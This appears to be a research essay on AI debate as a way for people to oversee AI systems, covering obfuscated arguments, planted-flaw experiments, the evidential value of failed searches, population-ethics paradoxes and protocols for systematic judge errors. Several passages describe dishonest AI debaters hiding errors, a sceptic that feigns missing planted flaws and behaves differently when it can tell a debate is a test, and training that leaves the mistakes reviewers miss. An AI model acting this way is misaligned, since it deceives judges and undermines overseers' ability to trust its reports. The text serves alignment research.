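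The experimenter can then vary the difficulty of the search without changing the tree. A debater that can run code finds the factor immediately if the primes have six digits, but no known method would find it in a reasonable time if they have 300. The experimenter knows the factors, so the judge can get a correct verdict on any interval in both cases. The experimenter can also add levels to the tree while keeping the primes the same, which separates the effect of length from the effect of search difficulty.

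The scores should separate knowing that an argument is wrong from knowing where. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs, with one score for telling valid proofs from invalid ones and another for naming the first wrong step. In a test of debate, the experimenter would put both questions to the critic and to the debater that wrote the argument, reward correct answers, and repeat the questions with ten times as much computation. The results would distinguish several kinds of failure:

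| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Neither debater recognises that the argument is wrong | The debaters lack the knowledge |
| The author can name the false step, but the critic can't | The author has hidden an error |
| Both know that the argument is wrong, but neither can name the false step, even with more computation | The argument is obfuscated |
| The critic names the false step, but the judge accepts it | The judge has made a mistake |

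The test has to include true arguments, because otherwise a critic that calls everything wrong would get a perfect score for recognising errors.

The test would also need planted flaws in software and scientific arguments, since a judge can learn to discount any argument that depends on factoring. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a way to insert errors of a chosen type and severity into papers automatically, but warns that a system could find the original paper online and compare the two versions. Using unpublished material would prevent this. The amount of searching needed to find a flaw is harder to control than in factoring problems, but the experimenter could vary how much of the program or paper someone has to understand to see the flaw.

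Planted flaws would show whether debaters can cope with obfuscated arguments, but not whether training produces such arguments. To test that, the experimenter would let models write their own arguments for claims known to be false, and record how many of the winning arguments fall into the third row of the table before and after training. With 1,024 leaves, the experimenter can check the whole tree, as M would, while allowing the debaters only 20 checks. If the judge is right about the leaf it sees but the debate reaches a different verdict from the full check, the debate has failed to expose the error.

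The experimenter could run ordinary recursive debate and prover-estimator debate on the same arguments. If the theory carries over to trained models, obfuscated arguments should win in recursive debate and earn no reward on average in prover-estimator debate. The experimenter could also use the true arguments in the test to measure how many correct answers a protocol loses by rejecting arguments that might be obfuscated, a number Barnes asked for.

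## When a judge may reject an argument without finding its flaw

A judge who rejects an argument because it might be obfuscated can't say which step is wrong. People often reject arguments this way, and they are right to. In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. He reasoned that a runner crossing a room has to cover half the distance, then half of what remains, then half of that, and so on without end. Since nobody can complete infinitely many tasks, he concluded, the runner never arrives.

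Anyone who heard this could refute the conclusion by walking across the room, but finding the faulty step took much longer. The usual answer relies on a theory of infinite sums that mathematicians made rigorous only in the nineteenth century. The distances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to exactly 1, so at a steady speed the total time is finite too. Some philosophers accept that runners arrive but think part of the puzzle remains, because the sum doesn't explain how anyone can finish a series that has no last step.

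### Surer of the answer than of the argument

G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the outside world in a similar way, as Jeremy Fantl describes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). Moore considered it more certain that he had a hand than that all the premises of a sceptical argument were true, or even any one of them. If the premises together implied that he didn't know he had a hand, he could reject the argument before deciding which premise to give up. He did suspect one premise in Bertrand Russell's version, that reasoning by analogy or induction never gives certain knowledge, but his reply didn't depend on that suspicion.

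In the debate about the two water pipes, Barnes was in Moore's position. She was more confident that perpetual motion is impossible than that the argument from Bernoulli's principle was sound, so she had good reason to reject the argument before anyone found its flaw.

Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. For example, a trick proof that 1 = 0 may hide a division by zero, but people who miss the division don't start to doubt arithmetic. Fantl thinks that people can also keep their knowledge on controversial subjects, such as vaccines or psychic powers, when they meet an apparently flawless argument against what they know. Clever people are always working on arguments for the other side, so nobody should be surprised by a misleading argument that is hard to fault. Fantl quotes the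 philosopher Tom Kelly, who asks what best explains the failure to find a flaw. If the best explanation is the reader's own limitations, the reader should keep the belief.

By this reasoning, an amateur can sometimes dismiss an argument that an expert should take seriously. A reader who knows no statistics might find a flawed statistical argument just as convincing as a sound one. A statistician would expect to notice the flaw, so a statistician's failure to find one is better evidence that the argument is sound. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur really makes it easier to keep knowledge in this way. But Fantl's comparison of novices and experts applies to debate, where the judge is an amateur by design. If a capable opponent finds no flaw, that can be strong evidence that the argument is sound, even though the judge's failure to find one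 is almost no evidence.

Scott Alexander came to a similar view through his own mistakes, which he describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, then of the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or waves from a meteor strike. Their theories contradicted each other, yet each seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he writes,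 then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way, and one should keep one's earlier opinion.

### A policy that also protects mistakes

People with false beliefs can follow the same policy. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds "weird". Someone who grew up in such a circle and ignores weird arguments will go on believing in astrology. Alexander also concedes that people who never learned this caution may be the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

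Fantl's claim covers only people who know that they are right, and someone who believes in astrology doesn't know that it works. This restriction gives little practical guidance, because a person with a false belief can feel just as certain. Fantl also discusses a puzzle that Gilbert Harman published and philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke. If I know that Tom stole the book, I know that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, so it seems I may ignore all such evidence in advance. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy my knowledge, and then I no longer know that the evidence is misleading. Fantl accepts this, but thinks my knowledge will often survive evidence that I should have expected anyway.

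He gives the example of a patient whose surgeon has diagnosed a broken wrist bone. In a company doctor's office, the patient sees an X-ray with the note "No visible fracture". The patient can't read X-rays but should still become less sure of the diagnosis, because such an X-ray would be surprising if the bone were broken. It would be much weaker evidence if the patient had expected the company's doctor to produce a convincing case against a fracture whatever the facts were. In a debate, both sides produce a case whatever the facts are, so the judge learns nothing from the mere existence of an argument for either answer.

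John Stuart Mill thought that someone who can't refute the reasons on the opposite side should suspend judgment. Fantl considers this too strict, since it would mean that many people who can't refute Zeno don't know that things move. But Mill's advice suits a debate judge better than it suits Zeno's listeners, who could see people walking. Moore could likewise see his hand, and Alexander could rely on professors. Developers want to use debate on questions where the judge has no such independent evidence. A judge who starts at 50% and stays there after an unconvincing debate still has no answer.

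The honest debater may have independent evidence that they can't pass on to the judge. In another of Fantl's examples, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer can't explain how they got there but remembers committing the crime. The jury doesn't have that memory and could reasonably take the fingerprints as evidence of innocence. An honest debater can similarly be right to reject an obfuscated argument even though the judge can't yet tell that the debater is right.

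A dishonest sceptic can also use this policy, by asking the judge to reject any long, sound argument as it would Zeno's. Barnes and Christiano feared this after the physics debates. To decide whether such a request is fair, the judge needs to know how likely the opponent would have been to find a flaw if one existed.

### What a failed search is worth

Let s be the probability that a search finds a flaw if the argument has one. Suppose critics search 1,000 sound arguments and 1,000 flawed ones, and never report a flaw in a sound argument. If s is 0.9, all 1,000 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones pass the search, so the odds that a passing argument is sound are 10 to 1. If s is 0.02, 980 flawed arguments pass, and the odds are only 1.02 to 1. In general, a failed search multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/(1 − s).

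The effect depends on how likely the person thought it was, before the search, that the argument was sound:

| s | The odds multiply by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.0% | 50.3% |

The last column shows what happens to people who are already 99% sure that an argument is flawed. If they are poor at finding flaws, a failed search hardly changes their minds, and it shouldn't. If they would find 99 flaws in 100, it should leave them undecided. Fantl's amateur and expert differ in this way. He uses the same calculation in the form

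P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF),

where M means that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless. In the simple case in the table, P(AF | M) is 1 − s.

In the RSA-2048 debate, s is close to 1 for the short proof that the number is composite and close to 0 for the argument that it has no factors. In the tree with 1,024 leaves and one false leaf, s is about 0.02 for a judge who checks 20 random leaves.

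Searching again helps if the second search would fail for different reasons. About 114 independent searches with an s of 0.02 provide as much evidence as one with an s of 0.9. But a second copy of the same model will probably miss many of the flaws that the first copy missed, so multiplying the factors would exaggerate the evidence.

Critics can also report flaws that aren't there. Fantl points out that people tend to see flaws in arguments against what they already believe. Let s be the probability that a critic objects to a flawed argument, and f the probability that the critic objects to a sound one. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the odds that the argument is sound multiply by (1 − f)/(1 − s). If the critic objects, the odds that it is flawed multiply by s/f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, these factors are 7 and 3. If a dishonest sceptic says that every long argument must contain a flaw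 somewhere, s and f are both 1, so the objection is no evidence of a flaw. If the judge accepts only objections that name a false step, and can check that step, f falls to the rate at which the judge mistakes a true step for a false one. But s also falls when the critic knows there is a flaw and can't say where.

### Long arguments start at a disadvantage

The judge also needs a starting probability. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the probability that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A failed search with an s of 0.9 raises this to about 85%, while one with an s of 0.02 leaves it at about 37%. Without any search, the argument would reach 90% only if each step were about 99.9% likely to be right.

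With arguments of this length, Moore's comparison has to be between the denial of the conclusion and the claim that all the steps are right. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the conclusion is false but 99% sure of each of 100 steps. Comparing the denial with one step at a time would favour the argument, because each step is more certain. Yet the person can consistently hold these opinions if they believe that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one, as with the ten blocks of code and their one hidden bug.

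The calculation can also be too pessimistic. If all 100 steps rely on the same lemma and nothing else could go wrong, they are right or wrong together, and the whole argument is 99% likely to be sound. A judge who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other can infer only that the probability for the whole argument is between 0 and 99%. A dishonest sceptic who multiplies 0.99 by itself a hundred times has assumed that the steps are independent, and the honest debater can challenge that assumption. The result depends just as much on the probability of each step. If the steps are independent, raising that probability from 99% to 99.99% raises the probability for the whole argument from 37% to 99%.

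### How much of the truth advantage remains

Suppose the critic never objects to a sound argument and the judge accepts every argument that survives the search. The judge then accepts all the sound arguments and a share 1 − s of the flawed ones, which is 10% when s = 0.9 and 98% when s = 0.02. The difference between the two acceptance rates is s, and no other use of the search results makes it larger. For example, accepting only half of the surviving arguments halves the difference.

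When s varies, the judge does much better by estimating it for each argument. Dishonest debaters will prefer arguments with a low s, because these survive more often. If they use only such arguments and the judge can't tell them from arguments with a high s, surviving a search multiplies the odds by only 1.02 for every argument. Even a short, honest proof then gets almost no credit for surviving, although any competent critic could have found a flaw if there were one. A judge who can recognise the short proof can accept it and remain undecided about the long argument.

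A debater's choice of argument can be evidence. Suppose honest debaters have an argument that critics can search well in 80% of debates and always use it when they do, while dishonest debaters always use one that critics can't search. A judge who can tell these two kinds of argument apart should divide the odds that a hard-to-search argument supports the right answer by five, because honest debaters offer such arguments in only 20% of debates. This would restore a truth advantage on average, but the judge would reject many of the true answers in that 20%. Nobody knows the real percentage. If honest debaters have to use hard-to-search arguments as often as dishonest ones do, and s is equally low for both, almost no advantage remains.

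### Arguing about how easy a flaw would be to find

The debaters could argue about s itself, although Barnes and Christiano recognised that an expert's view of s may rest on experience that a layperson can't check. A debater could also support a claim about s with another hundred-step argument, which would leave the judge with the original problem. But some evidence about s consists of results that a judge can count without knowing the subject.

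Alexander found such evidence when he read several cranks whose theories contradicted each other. Debaters could produce it by arguing for both answers to each of 100 yes-or-no questions. Half of the 200 arguments would have false conclusions, so the judge would know that at least 100 were flawed without knowing any of the answers. If the critics can show the judge a false step in only two of them, then s is at most 2% for arguments of this kind. If the debaters earn a reward for winning, the test also includes the errors they hide best. But the test gives only an average value of s. In the RSA-2048 debate, that average would cover both a short proof and a search for factors, although s is very different for the two. The honest debater would have to show that its argument belongs to a group with a higher s, such as short proofs, and the judge could ask for results on that group alone.

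Developers could also plant flaws in sound arguments and count how many the critic finds. If the critic finds 45 out of 50, the best estimate of s is 0.9. With so few trials, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.97, so a failed search could multiply the odds that an argument is sound by about 5 to 30. When Xi and colleagues planted errors in machine-learning papers, GPT-5 included the altered passage among its ten suspects 39.1% of the time. If an expert checked all ten passages and found nothing wrong, the odds that a paper was free of such an error would rise by a factor of only about 1.6. Estimates of s from planted flaws are too high if those flaws are easier to find than the ones a dishonest debater would create.

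A third method compares two critics who search the same arguments separately. Suppose the second critic finds 20 flaws, 15 of which the first critic also found. This suggests that the first critic finds about 75% of flaws. But the estimate leaves out flaws that neither critic can find. Adding a thousand obfuscated arguments to the collection wouldn't change the estimate, so the method is least reliable for obfuscated arguments, which are the ones the judge most needs it for.

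The debaters have reasons to distort all these results. A dishonest sceptic may pretend not to notice planted flaws so that s looks low and the judge gives sound arguments less credit for surviving its search. To discourage this, developers could mix arguments with planted flaws into ordinary debates and penalise the sceptic for each flaw it misses. This works only if the sceptic can't tell which debates are tests. Otherwise it could point out the planted flaws to avoid the penalty, and still claim in real debates that the flaw is too well hidden to find.

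A debater can also try to raise the judge's s. Fantl recommends that authors present the strongest objections to their arguments one after another, because this teaches readers what a flaw in that kind of argument would look like. In the iceberg debates, an honest debater could first show the judge how someone might switch between "the ice" and "the ice and the air", then let the judge look for the same mistake in the disputed argument. Fantl admits that the hardest part is giving readers good reason to believe the author has covered the best objections. A lay judge would have particular trouble with this, since a dishonest debater can present only the objections it knows how to answer.

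## Value questions: the Repugnant Conclusion and other stepwise arguments

A judge who rejects an argument without finding its flaw needs some other reason to think the conclusion false. Zeno's listeners could reject his conclusion that motion is impossible because they could see people walking. When an argument is about what is good or right, the judge's only reason may be that the conclusion seems badly wrong.

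The best-known example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit derived what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit found this unacceptable, but he couldn't say with confidence where the argument failed.

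### From A to Z

Philosophers call Parfit's argument the Mere Addition Paradox. A handout for an ethics course at Pomona College (2021) puts numbers on it:

1. In population A, 100 people each have a quality of life of 1.
2. A+ contains the same 100 people at 1 and another 100 people at 0.4, whose lives are still worth living. Adding them harms nobody, so A+ is not worse than A.
3. In B, all 200 people are at 0.8. Compared with A+, the total rises from 140 to 160, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the inequality disappears. So B is better than A+.
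4. Since B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A.

Each round doubles the population and lowers the quality of life by a fifth. After 21 rounds, about 210 million people have a quality of life below 0.01. If such lives are barely worth living, this population, Z, is the one in the Repugnant Conclusion.

The last step of each round has a gap. As Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, notes, it requires that one can always compare two populations. A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes this gap by making the original people slightly better off, and he needs only three worlds:

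| World | People and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | the same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million |

Everyone in A would prefer A+, and the extra people in A+ have lives worth living, so A+ is better than A. Z has a higher total, a higher average and more equality than A+, so Z is better than A+. By transitivity (if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z), Z is better than A. Huemer accepts this argument and calls the Repugnant Conclusion one of the few genuine theorems of ethics.

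Most philosophers reject one of the premises instead. Huemer and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describe the main options, each of which has a cost:

| View | What it rejects | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Only average welfare matters | Adding people | One person in constant torture is worse than millions of people tortured slightly less |
| Only lives above a threshold make the world better | Adding people | With a threshold of 10, Huemer's Z is worse than a world of 1 million people at −100 |
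| No gain makes up for losing the best things in life | Levelling | Letting a few people hear Mozart may matter more than feeding millions |
| "Better than" is not transitive | Combining the comparisons | Someone can pay for a series of improvements and end up where they started |

The last problem is known as the money pump. A person who prefers A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z would pay a little for each exchange and end up back where they started.

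Rocché points out in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* that philosophers disagree even about what would count as a solution. Knutsson thinks population ethics does have satisfactory answers, and that people disagree about them mainly because they start from different judgements, intuitions and background ideas. For example, some deny that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering.

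### Premises that can't all be true

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves that no theory can keep every plausible premise and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof holds even if we replace the demand to avoid that conclusion with a weaker one. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, also implies what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, it ranks a population of 1 million people in torment at a welfare level of −100 and 201 million people at 1 above a population of 1 million people at 100.

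Somewhat simplified, Arrhenius's five conditions are:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. For some number of people, giving all of them very good lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as a slight gain for one other person.
3. A slight loss for one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
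4. Some amount of suffering is bad enough that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding that suffering.
5. Some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism violates condition 5, and ranking by average welfare violates condition 4. The theorem resembles the tree of implications with coins in sealed envelopes, where a truth table proves that at least one leaf is false without showing which one. Anyone can open an envelope to check, but nobody knows a comparable test for a moral principle.

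Arrhenius sees three options: give up one of the conditions, become a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explain why the theorems matter less than they seem to. The theorems also rely on assumptions that aren't on the list of conditions, including that a finite series of slight decreases leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Someone who denies this can avoid the proofs' conclusions, or find some of the conditions less plausible. The proofs can also contain mathematical errors. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems* corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, which Arrhenius favours. Mathematicians can settle whether such a proof is valid, but its validity doesn't determine which condition to drop.

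If every theory has some unwelcome implication, avoiding this particular one may deserve less weight. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues' *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*. They agree that implying the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to make a theory inadequate, that the paradox is no reason to doubt ethics as a whole, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true. They also disagree about why it deserves less weight:

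- Intuitions about enormous populations may be unreliable.
- The impossibility theorems may be good arguments for the conclusion.
- The conclusion may never affect a real choice, because real populations can't grow without limit.
- "A life worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular context.
- If the two populations consist of different people, the larger one may be no worse for anyone.

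Each signatory endorses at least one of these reasons, and some signatories reject one or more of them.

### Faults too small to see

The argument from A to Z has many rounds, but each uses the same few principles, so a critic can reject one principle and stop the argument at the start. Spectrum arguments are harder to stop because they move from one end of a range to the other in steps so small that each seems harmless.

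In a 1990 example by Warren Quinn, a person wears a medical device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same. Each week, the wearer may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never move back down. Every increase looks worth taking. At the top, the wearer has $10 million and is in such pain that they would give it all back to return to zero. Quinn concluded that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next step will still look attractive.

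Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels use a spectrum of pleasures to argue against transitivity, a principle Temkin had already questioned in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987). Suppose the spectrum starts with fifty years of ecstasy, and each step cuts the intensity by a tenth and doubles the duration. Each step may look like an improvement. After 44 steps, the pleasure has less than 1% of its original intensity and lasts about 880 trillion years. According to Rachels, no amount of mild pleasure is as good as the fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer replies that nobody can imagine such a long time. He suggests starting with one second of ecstasy, which seems to him worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure.

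There are several ways to explain what goes wrong in the case of the device:

- One increase does serious harm, although the wearer can't feel the difference.
- Every increase does a little harm, and the harm adds up.
- Every comparison is correct, and "better than" isn't transitive.

The first explanation seems arbitrary, but a version of it is hard to avoid if one keeps transitivity and believes that some number of excellent days is better than any number of dull ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proof by Arrhenius that the series must then contain two kinds of day that differ only marginally, perhaps by one pinprick, where some number of the better kind is better than any number of the worse kind.

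On the second explanation, the fault is spread over all the steps. Suppose each setting adds a thousandth of the final pain. A judge who calls one increase harmless is almost right, but repeating that small error a thousand times adds up to ignoring all of the pain. If a debate ends at a single increase, even an opponent with unlimited computing power has no clearly false claim to show the judge.

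The judge can instead compare settings further apart, such as 0 and 500, where the difference is easy to feel. Under the 2020 debate rules, a debate ends when neither side will pay to continue, so an honest debater could refuse to pay for smaller steps once the disagreement is plain. This doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because even the large subclaims near the top of the tree look plausible.

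### Different from a hidden error

Barnes and Christiano used physics puzzles with known answers, so they could be confident that an argument for any other answer contained an error. Nobody can check the Repugnant Conclusion against a known answer. Philosophers may have failed to find a flaw in the argument for it because the flaw is well hidden, or because there isn't one.

Huemer's version of the argument is also short enough for a judge to consider in an afternoon, since it has only two comparisons and one appeal to transitivity. Critics have questioned all three steps, but they have no way of deciding which objection is right. More computation would help a debater look for a factor of RSA-2048, but it isn't clear what a debater would compute to decide whether adding worthwhile lives can make the world worse.

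Either side in a debate can exploit this uncertainty. A defender of the Repugnant Conclusion can point out that capable people have looked for a flaw in the argument for forty years without agreeing on one. An opponent can answer that the conclusion is so implausible that the argument must have a flaw, much as Moore rejected the sceptic's argument because he was surer that he had a hand. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit, late in his career, called part of his own earlier reasoning a mistake because "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

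Huemer takes a position in between. He accepts that people can know that things move without being able to refute Zeno, but he denies that every counterintuitive conclusion deserves the same treatment. Someone who is 95% sure that the Repugnant Conclusion is false can give Huemer's three premises for it at most a 5% chance of all being true. They must therefore seriously doubt at least one premise, giving it at least about a 32% chance of being false. If the argument had many more premises, they could doubt each one only slightly.

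It is also hard to measure how well critics find flaws in moral arguments. Developers could plant an invalid inference, as they could in a mathematical proof, but they would have to agree that a moral principle is false before they could plant it as a flaw.

### What could stand in for the truth

Training by debate needs a verdict to determine which debater to reward. On value questions, that verdict could be the judge's view after careful thought. This fits the aim of helping people work out what they would endorse if they could consider everything relevant. But the judge's views on an argument like Parfit's may be inconsistent. Many people accept each comparison and still reject the conclusion, so to be consistent they have to change at least one of these judgements on reflection.

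Huemer proposes tests for whether to revise an intuition:

1. Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions?
2. Can a likely bias explain it?
3. Do several independent arguments count against it?
4. Does it lack support from other intuitions or a satisfactory theory?
5. Does a natural theory explain the opposite view?

He thinks the intuition against Z fails all of them. People may imagine living in each world and choose the one they would rather live in. They picture a billion people much as they picture a million, and may think of a life barely worth living as a bad life. They also underestimate how much small quantities add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

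The same bias could count against Parfit's argument. Someone who underestimates how small losses add up might accept 21 reductions in quality of life and fail to notice how much the people in Z lack. Huemer's tests are therefore useful for organising a debate, but the debaters can still disagree about which intuitions the bias affects.

Agreement after reflection is another possible substitute. The joint statement shows that specialists can agree on a limited question, such as how much weight to give one implication, while the main question stays open. A debate could aim for such limited conclusions. But the 29 signatures don't show how many other specialists would refuse to sign, and people can reflect together and still agree on something false.

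Developers could also ask judges which of two answers is better, as in the 2020 debates. This suits many value questions, since an adviser can recommend one policy over another without claiming that it is the best possible one. But the paradox remains, because a judge may prefer A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z. The winner then depends on which two worlds the question mentions, so a debater who can choose them can control the result.

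The choice also affects who wins a recursive debate. The defender of Z wins if the judge looks at only one of Huemer's comparisons, because each comparison looks right, but the opponent wins if the judge compares A and Z directly. Developers have to decide beforehand which judgement counts for more, and in doing so they take a contested position in ethics.

### An argument against slavery

Prover-estimator debate favours stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims cause at most a small error about the conclusion. A chain of moral steps is unstable. Parfit's 21 rounds contain 42 comparisons. If all of them are correct, their ρ is at least 42, because denying any one breaks the chain. Huemer's version reaches the same kind of conclusion with a ρ of 3. The instability is a property of the argument used, so a shorter argument can remove much of it.

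A verdict that rests on many separate considerations can be far more stable. If nine out of ten considerations favour a policy and the majority decides, ρ is 2.25. The first claim in the joint statement is even more stable if any one of the five reasons is enough on its own. An estimator then has to deny every sound reason at once to reverse the claim, so ρ is 1. The reasons don't have to be compatible. The Repugnant Conclusion can't be both true and meaningless, but either would be a reason not to reject a theory for implying it.

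Counting considerations separately requires assuming that their values are additive. *The Significance of Value Additivity* discusses James Rachels's argument about euthanasia, in which one man drowns his cousin and another finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men's conduct seems equally bad, so Rachels infers that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objects that such arguments covertly assume that moral value is additive, so that a factor that makes no difference in one case makes none in any other. A list of ten considerations can hide the same assumption if some of them matter only in the presence of others.

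Moral considerations may also share an error, such as one mistaken intuition behind all ten. The post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

A procedure that trusts only stable arguments will therefore discount some sound arguments for reform, and the considerations it trusts instead may be wrong together. Abraham Lincoln's argument against slavery, in a private note usually dated to 1854, is a good test. Lincoln asks what could give one man, A, the right to enslave another, B:

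- If the reason is that A has lighter skin, anyone with lighter skin than A may enslave A.
- If it is that A is more intelligent, anyone more intelligent than A may enslave A.
- If it is that A has an interest in doing so, anyone with an interest in enslaving A may do it.

A won't accept these results, so A has to give up each justification. Lincoln's argument against slaveholding in general is conjunctive, because it fails if some other justification applies to B and could never apply to A. Lincoln refutes three justifications, so ρ is 3. A defender of slavery can always say that there must be another justification, just as a dishonest sceptic says that there must be a flaw somewhere. If Lincoln had refuted thirty, ρ would have been 30, and his argument would have counted as less trustworthy under the procedure even though it was more thorough.

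Opponents of slavery could also point to many separate considerations: the violence, the separation of families, the unpaid labour, the testimony of people who had escaped, and the promise of equality in the Declaration of Independence. Someone who was wrong about one or two of these could still be right about slavery. So a judge who weighed them properly could discount Lincoln's argument and still conclude that slavery was wrong.

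Many of the people who needed convincing didn't give these considerations their proper weight. A slaveholder who dismissed the testimony of enslaved people and thought of them as property would have misjudged most of the considerations in the same direction. With him as the judge, the broad argument was stable and gave the wrong answer. Lincoln's argument had an advantage here because it started from something the slaveholder already believed, that nobody had a right to enslave him.

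One example can't show how often this happens, and almost everyone now accepts this one's conclusion. Stepwise reasoning has also led people to terrible conclusions, and a rule against trusting it would have blocked some of those too. But the example shows that discounting stepwise arguments does the most harm when the judges share a prejudice, because a stepwise argument may then be the only one that doesn't depend on that prejudice.

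### Judges who are wrong in consistent ways

More judges don't correct a prejudice that they all share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving looks for a debate protocol that could tolerate such errors. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Irving gives Bob an extra power:

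1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate relies on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size. Irving isn't confident that this still holds for limited debaters, who can't consider every possible set of errors.

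The protection depends on which questions one counts. Suppose one in a million of the moral questions people ordinarily face is about a population of more than ten billion. People could get all of these wrong and still have an error rate of only 0.0001%, yet a debate about Z may consist almost entirely of such questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to them, and warns that debaters might concentrate on the ones people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI-generated research, where training pressure leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

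If developers measure ε against ordinary questions and set it at 1%, Bob can mark every question about enormous populations. Alice then can't use those answers to establish that Z is better than A. If she argues that A is better than Z, Bob can block her in the same way. The judge avoids a mistake but gets no answer. A reader raised the same problem about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob could mark every relevant question.

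Measuring ε against the questions that come up in debate gives Bob less power. Suppose debates about Parfit's chain reach each of its 42 comparisons equally often. With an ε of 3%, Bob can mark any one of them, which is enough to break the chain. If debates about Huemer's version reach its two comparisons and its appeal to transitivity equally often, Bob can't mark even one in full. But developers who measure ε this way have to assume that people are right about 97% of the questions debaters choose to ask, which is much less certain than people being right about 97% of everyday questions.

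Bob's rule would usually be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time. Developers would test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to know in advance which answers Bob will need to reject, and Irving hasn't found a way to build up that knowledge during the debate.

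Someone also has to choose ε. The same reader asked how an experiment could measure it when nobody has the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, which would give some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little, but this bases ε on usefulness instead of safety. Specialists in population ethics have had decades and still disagree, so there is no agreed set of better answers against which to measure anyone's errors.

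Irving gives an example of systematic bias closer to the developers' own work. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people tend to be optimistic that a new safety method will work. Everyone who judges such a debate may share that optimism.
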